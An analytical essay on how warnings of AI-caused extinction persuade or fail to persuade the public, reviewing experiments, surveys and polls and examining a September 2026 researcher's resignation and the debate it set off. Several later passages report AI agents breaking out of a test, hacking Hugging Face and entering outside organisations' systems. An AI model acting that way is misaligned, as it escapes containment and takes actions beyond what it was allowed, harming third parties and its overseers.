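Some critics think warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, which were about AI as a threat to humanity,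 present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing similar.

Reading about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, which gave the critics some support, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

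These ratings test only part of the critics' claim. Participants could rate both dangers as highly as they liked, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Warnings of extinction might crowd other subjects out of the news and the legislative agenda even if they leave each reader's concerns unchanged.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a much longer warning. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

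Participants chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which the researchers record as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. (The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.)

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
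|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

If the arguments are good, newcomers should change their minds most, because other people have already taken those arguments into account. But newcomers are least able to spot a weak argument. Before the event, people who knew the subject well were not significantly more worried than people who hardly knew it. Afterwards, those with less experience tended to be more worried. They may have given the arguments more weight than they will once they have heard more replies. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, too few to add much to these results.

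The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. Some people may also have given higher answers because they thought he wanted them to. Kestin and Soares take a rise in confidence as further evidence that people had really changed their beliefs. It may be, but good salesmanship also makes people more confident. A better test would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or an equally able sceptic, and question both groups again some months later.

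Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation of AI, studied which warnings would make people act. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs ranked first among the messages' six themes, children second, and existential risk last.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. It also relies on people to predict their own behaviour, since the researchers did not record whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. A message can also explain a danger well even if it recruits few campaigners, but the researchers did not measure what participants believed about AI before and after reading.

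Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death. Research on fear appeals gives this explanation little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis included 89 samples in which death was mentioned, and none of the three predictions they tested from the theory behind this explanation held up. But those predictions were about when mentioning death would make a message more or less effective, and health messages don't mention the death of everyone.

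### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

Researchers can also learn why a warning fails by asking the people who reject it. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In one survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a second survey, which asked people for their reasons. About 31% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their answers by theme.

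The most common reason, which 36% of them gave, was that other problems mattered more. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war (one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad"), and others thought climate change was more urgent. These people did not necessarily think AI was safe. The comparison was presumably meant to show how serious the danger was, but it gave them another claim to dispute.

Another 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, though some of them worried about other harms, and 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. One respondent complained that Siri could not reliably take dictation. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. Smaller groups said that people would always control AI (9%), mentioned its benefits (9%), or thought it could not cause harm (5%). Only 3% brought up science fiction.

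People seldom know when they are rationalising, so these answers cannot rule out any of the biases discussed earlier. But a speaker doesn't need to diagnose her listeners to answer their objections. Telling someone who says "not yet" that he is in denial doesn't answer him, because he needs to hear when the danger might arrive and how long it would take to prepare.

### Whether evidence can overcome distrust

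In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested how well answering people's reasons persuades believers in conspiracy theories, who are supposed to be especially hard to persuade. Participants described a theory they believed, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,290 people to different versions of the conversation or of the rating procedure.

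| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Chatbot told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

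Only the version without facts and reasoning was clearly less effective than the standard one. There, the chatbot still said the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In a second experiment with 903 people, a conversation lowered confidence by 14.6 points, and a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8. A chat about an unrelated subject lowered it by 1.4.

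In combined data from three experiments, people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more. But even among people with fairly low trust, confidence fell by about 10.7 points more than in the comparison groups. People who distrust a source can therefore still respond to its evidence.

These results are harder to apply to a warning about extinction. Many conspiracy theories concern past events, such as the moon landings, which left records that a chatbot can cite. There is less evidence of this kind for a forecast about a technology that nobody has built. In addition, Costello and colleagues studied how to get people to give up a belief, which may be different from getting them to adopt an alarming one.

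### Informing people and moving them

Fear appeals, climate messages and talks about AI can change people's minds, but a change of mind does not show that the message informed them. A message informs people if it changes their minds more when the evidence is strong than when it is weak. Sad music can make a warning more affecting whether the warning is true or false, so it does not help listeners tell which it is.

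Researchers could test this by giving half an audience a strong argument about AI and the other half a weak one, both delivered equally well. If the weak argument changed people's views just as much, they would be responding to the delivery. None of the three AI trials made this comparison. Costello and colleagues' first experiment came closer by comparing a standard conversation with one that lacked facts and reasoning. The standard conversation changed people's views almost three times as much.

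Speakers can also mislead people with true facts. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend drawing attention to present harms, and cite the public's strong reaction to news stories about young people who died by suicide after talking to chatbots. They acknowledge that a vivid case can make such harm seem more common than it is, but consider these stories useful for getting AI onto the political agenda "regardless of how common they may be". A speaker who tells such a story without saying how common the harm is may win support for regulation but leave people with a less accurate picture of the risk.

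A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs also has a hidden purpose, which is what suspicious listeners expect. She can reply that job losses matter too, and that nobody has to give every reason for supporting a law. Her reply is fair if she believes what she says about jobs and doesn't hide her main concern when someone asks. If she hid it and listeners found out, they would have good reason to discount what she said next.

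*How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* mentions ethical objections to deliberately frightening people to change their behaviour. But an accurate account of a grave danger naturally frightens people, and a doctor who described a tumour cheerfully might mislead her patient. The speaker can check whether each frightening detail helps listeners judge how likely or how bad the danger is. Unlike a photograph of a frightened child, a description of how an AI system escaped its controls in a test may help them do this.

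### Who should speak, and what they should disclose

Campaigners often look for a speaker the audience already likes or agrees with. This can help when people would unfairly give the warning less weight if it came from someone else, and it can keep the warning from being associated with one political side. However, shared values do not make a speaker more likely to be right, and a popular speaker who has not studied the danger can only repeat what others have told him.

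A warning is better evidence when it comes from several people with different politics and interests who have each examined the danger separately. They should say which of them relied on the same research. Listeners may dislike any of them simply for bringing bad news, but good evidence can offset some of that dislike.

Speakers also have to decide whether to disclose their motives. Costello and colleagues found no reliable loss of persuasion when participants knew in advance that the chatbot was meant to change their minds. But their experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so disclosure may have moderately reduced persuasion. Admitting to a financial interest could reduce it more, judging by Barnes and colleagues' experiments on scientists' conflicts of interest.

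A speaker who owns shares in a company should say so if she wants listeners to judge her warning on its merits, though she might keep quiet if she wanted only to persuade them. Disclosure gives her a reason to offer evidence that doesn't depend on her word. If she hides the shares, an opponent may reveal them later, and listeners will then also wonder why she hid them.

### How to state uncertainty

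"AI could kill everyone" is easy to ignore because it could mean one chance in a million or nine in ten. A speaker may fear that admitting uncertainty will also give listeners an excuse to ignore her, and some people do round a small probability down to zero. Still, the experiments with winter weather suggest that people trust a warning more when it includes a probability. Those forecasters had records to support their figures, so a speaker without such a record should explain how she reached her figure and what evidence would lower it.

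*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an online essay by someone who wants to persuade the public that AI is dangerous, argues that overstating certainty insults listeners and lets them dismiss the speaker as a crank. It suggests that someone who hears that humanity is 99% certain to die will not wait to hear the assumptions behind the figure. This is plausible, though the essay offers no experimental evidence. But many newcomers at Harvard became more worried after a talk based on a book whose title says that everyone will die, although they may have been unusually willing to listen.

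A speaker can also mislead people by sounding moderate. If she believes the danger is 95% likely, she should say so rather than say 50% to seem reasonable. She should add that many experts give much lower figures and explain where she disagrees with them.

She should also say what her figure assumes. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% if companies proceed unimpeded and at 10% if governments restrain them, and thinks the two scenarios equally likely. Her overall estimate is then 35%. Listeners who hear only "60%" will overestimate how worried she is. They may also call it a false alarm if governments step in and nothing happens, even though the 60% applied only if companies proceeded unimpeded.

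### Whether to name an action

Research on fear appeals suggests that a speaker should tell people what they can do, preferably something they need to do only once. She must also be honest about how much it would achieve. A letter to a legislator is easy to write, but one letter is very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, and saying otherwise to keep people from despair would misinform them. She can truthfully say that the letter would matter only if many others wrote too. Familiar advice isn't always effective either. Environmental agencies widely promote telling people the size of their carbon footprint, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that this did not change people's behaviour.

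When a speaker proposes a remedy along with a warning, listeners may let their opinion of the remedy affect their estimate of the danger. She can reduce this problem by describing several remedies that appeal to different political views, but she should not include any she thinks useless just to seem balanced. She can also present the evidence for the danger first and ask listeners to write down how likely they think the danger is before she proposes a remedy.

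## Applying the checks to the warnings of September 2026

PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, had announced his resignation from Anthropic the day before, Tuesday 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In his first post, which The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reproduces, he accused both companies of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence. He wrote in another post in the thread that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and this was the line that spread furthest.

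Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems follow human intentions, replied publicly that Coxon was right. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the figure was his own, not the company's.

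Coxon reported what other people believe and gave no probability, while Hubinger gave his own probability for a longer period. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would put about 4.4% before the end of 2030, but neither man thinks the risk is spread evenly. Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, and Hubinger rated that risk low. Both fear later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

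The argument went on for weeks. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Altman agreed. The next day, Coxon told the BBC there was "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity in the near term unless companies soon slowed down, as The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

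### The charge of marketing

Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, called the warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises a technology's power. The check for this charge is whether the speakers would have given the same warnings if they thought AI was harmless. Part of the evidence is what they gave up by speaking.

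Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their stock becomes theirs, and that Coxon left after four. He therefore gave up his Anthropic shares and could not profit from a rise in their value. He had spent longer at OpenAI, though, and any shares he kept from there could still gain from a warning that impressed investors. Gizmodo noted that he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting, but this is poor evidence either way, because a frightened man and a publicity seeker would both want a large audience.

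Hubinger kept his job, so he made no such sacrifice. But an employee who announces that his company has no plan for controlling its future product is not obviously helping to sell it. Anthropic responded to the warnings by stressing the strength of its safeguards, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. One would expect that response from a company that found the warnings awkward.

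Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI will soon have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses they publish before selling shares to the public. Companies list remote dangers in these documents partly so that investors cannot later complain that they weren't told. A sentence about extinction in a prospectus would therefore be weak evidence either that the company believes in the danger or that it is advertising.

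The charge would be fair if someone showed that the companies had encouraged the posts, or that they reward staff for alarming the public. Coxon's lost shares and Anthropic's defensive reply count against the charge, though not decisively. Ball (2026) is scathing about the warnings in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, but he thinks both men acted in good faith. He suggests only that alarm might become a kind of salesmanship, which could happen even if the warning were sincere.

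Anyone who discounts Hubinger's opinion because of his employer should also discount Huang's, since Nvidia sells chips to the companies that a slowdown would restrain. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind who has spoken publicly about the risks, has told listeners to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

### Too junior, or too political

In an essay for Prospect, Ball found it odd that the resignation of a "junior researcher" had set off such a large debate. Tenbarge stressed how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic, putting it at about six weeks or at most a few months. This is hard to reconcile with her other complaint, about a billionaires' campaign, because such a new employee is an unlikely spokesman for one. She may, however, have meant the people who spread his posts.

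Coxon's rank matters less for some of his claims than for others. He said that the people around him were afraid, and his three years among them make him a competent witness to that, at least for those who confided in him, but not an authority on whether the fear is justified. He also told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried that competition would lead it to do so later. A fair listener should therefore give his warning less weight than if he had revealed evidence of a hidden accident.

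Listeners who think Coxon too junior can set him aside and ask whether more senior people agree. Hubinger does, and Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, as saying that more senior AI developers are generally more worried. If he is right, inexperience does not explain the fear. But this is one employee's impression, and the pattern may have another explanation. Anthropic has presented itself as safety-minded since its founding, so the people who joined first may have been the most worried to begin with.

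The charge that the warnings are political has come mainly from the top of government. Donald Trump called fears of rogue AI a hoax and described limits on the technology as part of a "sick conspiracy". That accuses everyone who worries about AI, and it would be fairer if concern followed party lines more neatly. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, have both called for federal action. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also rejected the warning. Observers who look for political motives in a 27-year-old's resignation should be just as ready to look for them in the Pentagon's reply.

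### Whether insiders must know

Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say such things. Ball, who reports the remark, answers that Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists. Their dismay is a good reason to trust Hinton less about consciousness, and perhaps a slight reason to trust him less in general, but a machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

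Sanders is right that it would be unfair to ignore the insiders, but he wrongly treats them as many separate witnesses who agree. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked for the same company and have probably learned many of the same arguments, so their three warnings are much weaker evidence than three independent ones. Marks also attached a letter in which more than 1,000 research staff at leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Someone could sign that letter while thinking that the chance of extinction is 1%, or that the real danger is something else.

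*Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an article on the Albanian news site Mesazhi, reports that the BBC spoke to people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and who doubted that AI would cause mass death. One of them, a former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there, thought his fear was exaggerated because he offered so little detail or proof. Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" therefore includes people who don't share the belief.

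Two projects give some idea of how many do, but neither can settle it. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of the leading laboratories. It had published 12 of them when the Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, described them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and too many came from safety teams.

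The second project is a much larger survey, which the research group AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered a question about extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18%. These figures support Hubinger less than they seem to, because the question included outcomes in which nobody dies and only about a tenth of the people contacted took part. Half of the respondents put the danger at 10% or more. The share of all researchers with that view would be only a quarter if they were three times as likely to respond as the rest, and three quarters if the rest were three times as likely to respond as they were.

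The survey predates Coxon's resignation by almost two years, and hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Someone who had already taken this into account learned little in September about whether AI researchers worry, and should not have changed his estimate much, while someone who had thought only novelists had this fear learned much more. Coxon's most informative claim was that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public, which would mean that their public statements have understated their concern. Hubinger and Marks support part of this claim by speaking openly, but outsiders cannot check what their colleagues say in private.

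### Whether insiders know how extinction would happen

Ball and the AI researcher Gary Marcus raised a better objection, that people can be experts in building AI without knowing how it would kill anyone. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, he pointed to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Ball said he could have made up the rest of the story without any inside knowledge. According to Talking Points Memo, Marcus argued that most of the insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. Marcus also thought that Coxon was "exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon". But he found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting, so he did not dismiss the whole warning.

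The check is whether the speaker is competent in the relevant subject, and the warning involves at least three. For the warning to come true, AI has to become far more capable than people, its makers have to lose control of it, and it then has to be able to kill everyone. People who train AI systems know a good deal about the first step and something about the second. A listener would do better to ask specialists in disease, food supply, power grids and weapons about the third.

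As an invented example, suppose an insider puts the chances of the three steps at 60%, 50% and one in three, which multiply to 10%. A listener accepts the first two figures on the insider's authority. Specialists could then lower his total to 0.9% by persuading him that the third chance is only 3%, or raise it to 20% by persuading him that it is two in three. He would learn more from them than from another AI researcher who agrees with the insider.

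Insiders' ignorance of the third step is a reason to give their figure less weight, but not evidence that the step is impossible. Believers often reply that a person can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. The comparison is only partly useful, because chess players start with equal forces, whereas people would start with the factories, the power stations and the armies. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far greater intelligence could make up for that, and people can't answer that question just by knowing how to train a language model.

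A more detailed and vivid account of an engineered plague could have won over more viewers without giving them any more reason to believe Coxon. Evidence about the weakest step would be more useful, such as a study of whether an AI system could overcome the practical difficulties of making a weapon without human help.

Ball also complained that Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air". Hubinger's post did not explain it, so readers of the post can treat it only as a report of how worried he is. Such a figure can still be honest and useful, since people can have degrees of belief about events that have never happened. Huang's zero is no better explained and is much harder to defend. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so someone who really put the chance at zero could not change his mind whatever an AI system did.

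Critics have also appealed to track records. Jones lists failed predictions from the technology industry, including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars. Other people made these predictions about other technologies, and Jones chose them because they failed. A fair test would use all the predictions Coxon and Hubinger had made about AI. Jones's examples do suggest that executives expect things to happen too soon, which is a reason to doubt Coxon's dates more than his fear.

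The only physical evidence Coxon offered was the Hugging Face incident. He said the agents had acted entirely of their own accord. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, instead stresses that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet, and that they could have stopped the agents at any time if they had been watching. Both accounts can be true, because nobody told the agents to attack another company and better security would have prevented the attack. The incident should make a listener more confident that AI systems sometimes do serious things nobody asked for, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a future system could resist people trying to switch it off.

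Another gap, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, is that Coxon does not say what people are supposed to do. In his posts and interviews, Coxon did urge researchers to reconsider their work, and he suggested coordination between companies and a temporary ban on making models more capable. These are mostly steps for companies and governments. The complaint is therefore fair on behalf of ordinary readers, who may only be frightened by a threat without a remedy, but it is no reason to doubt the forecast.

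### Laughter among AI workers

Some of the AI workers whom the BBC approached replied with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". Their laughter is evidence of safety only if they would have been less likely to laugh at a real danger. Outsiders may find it reassuring anyway, as people in a waiting room do when nobody else reacts to smoke. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs an AI safety company, told the BBC that people reacted this way partly because the idea that AI would kill everyone was old to employees. If they were laughing at the press for discovering a familiar worry, their laughter is almost no evidence of how large the worry should be.

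The sceptics' reasons deserve more attention than their jokes. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. This is a good answer to anyone who says that extinction is certain, but Hubinger said that it was more than 10% likely. To rebut that claim, Fraser would need to show that extinction is improbable, not just that it isn't inevitable. Evidence that models become more obedient as they grow more capable would support his case much more strongly.

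People who believe a warning can also react without examining it. When Hinton endorsed the 10% figure on *Newsnight*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, said only "Wow. Oh my god." Her shock was no more informative about the figure than the workers' amusement. She might have asked Hinton how he reached it and what would lower it.

### Whether the public moved

Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views, by Mint's count. Lichtenberg (2026) asked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this warning spread when so many like it had not. Ball suggested that it may have been a last straw for people who were already uneasy. Three pollsters surveyed Americans about AI in the following weeks.

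| Poll | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% in August | 39% on 17–20 September |
| Navigator: favourable view of AI | 42% in September | 46% on 1–5 October |
| Navigator: unfavourable view of AI | 51% in September | 45% on 1–5 October |
| AP-NORC: AI is developing too fast | no earlier figure | 64%, published 8 October |

The rise in the first row may be sampling error rather than an effect of the warnings, even though 39% was the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. They questioned only 1,277 adults, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the difference between the two is about 4 points. The later poll also found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be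 good and 13% thought it would be bad.

By early October, opinion had become more favourable. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) found the largest swings among Republicans and older men. Among older men, favourable views of AI led unfavourable ones by 10 points in December 2025, trailed by 10 in September 2026, and led by 12 in October. Over the same period, Republicans went from 17 points favourable to 1 point unfavourable and back to 15 points favourable. Part of these swings is chance, because each group is only a fraction of the sample. If the swings are real, opinion dipped in September, and whatever caused the dip wore off within weeks.

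*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports the AP-NORC figure of 64%. This shows widespread unease, but a single poll cannot show whether the unease grew in September. None of these questions mentions extinction. A person could double their estimate of the danger and still like AI because it helps them at work. Similarly, many people in earlier polls called extinction likely but did not make AI a priority.

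Even a large change would be hard to attribute to Coxon and Hubinger, because so much else happened. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August, and Google confirmed three cases on 18 September, while Reuters and Ipsos were still collecting answers. Amodei had called for a slowdown on 12 September, and 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies asking for one. Before the October survey, Trump argued at a summit he held with technology executives that their companies should regulate themselves. That might have reassured his supporters in particular, which would fit the recovery among Republicans.

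To separate these influences, a pollster would have needed to question the same people before and after 8 September and ask which news each had heard. Even then, most people who had read about Coxon would also have read about the hacking. Researchers could separate the influences better with an experiment that randomly gave some people the warnings, some a report of the security incidents, some both and some neither. They might find that the warnings have little effect alone but a large effect on people who have just read about the incidents. In that case, no one could say how much of September's unease was due to each, because the effect would depend on people having read both.
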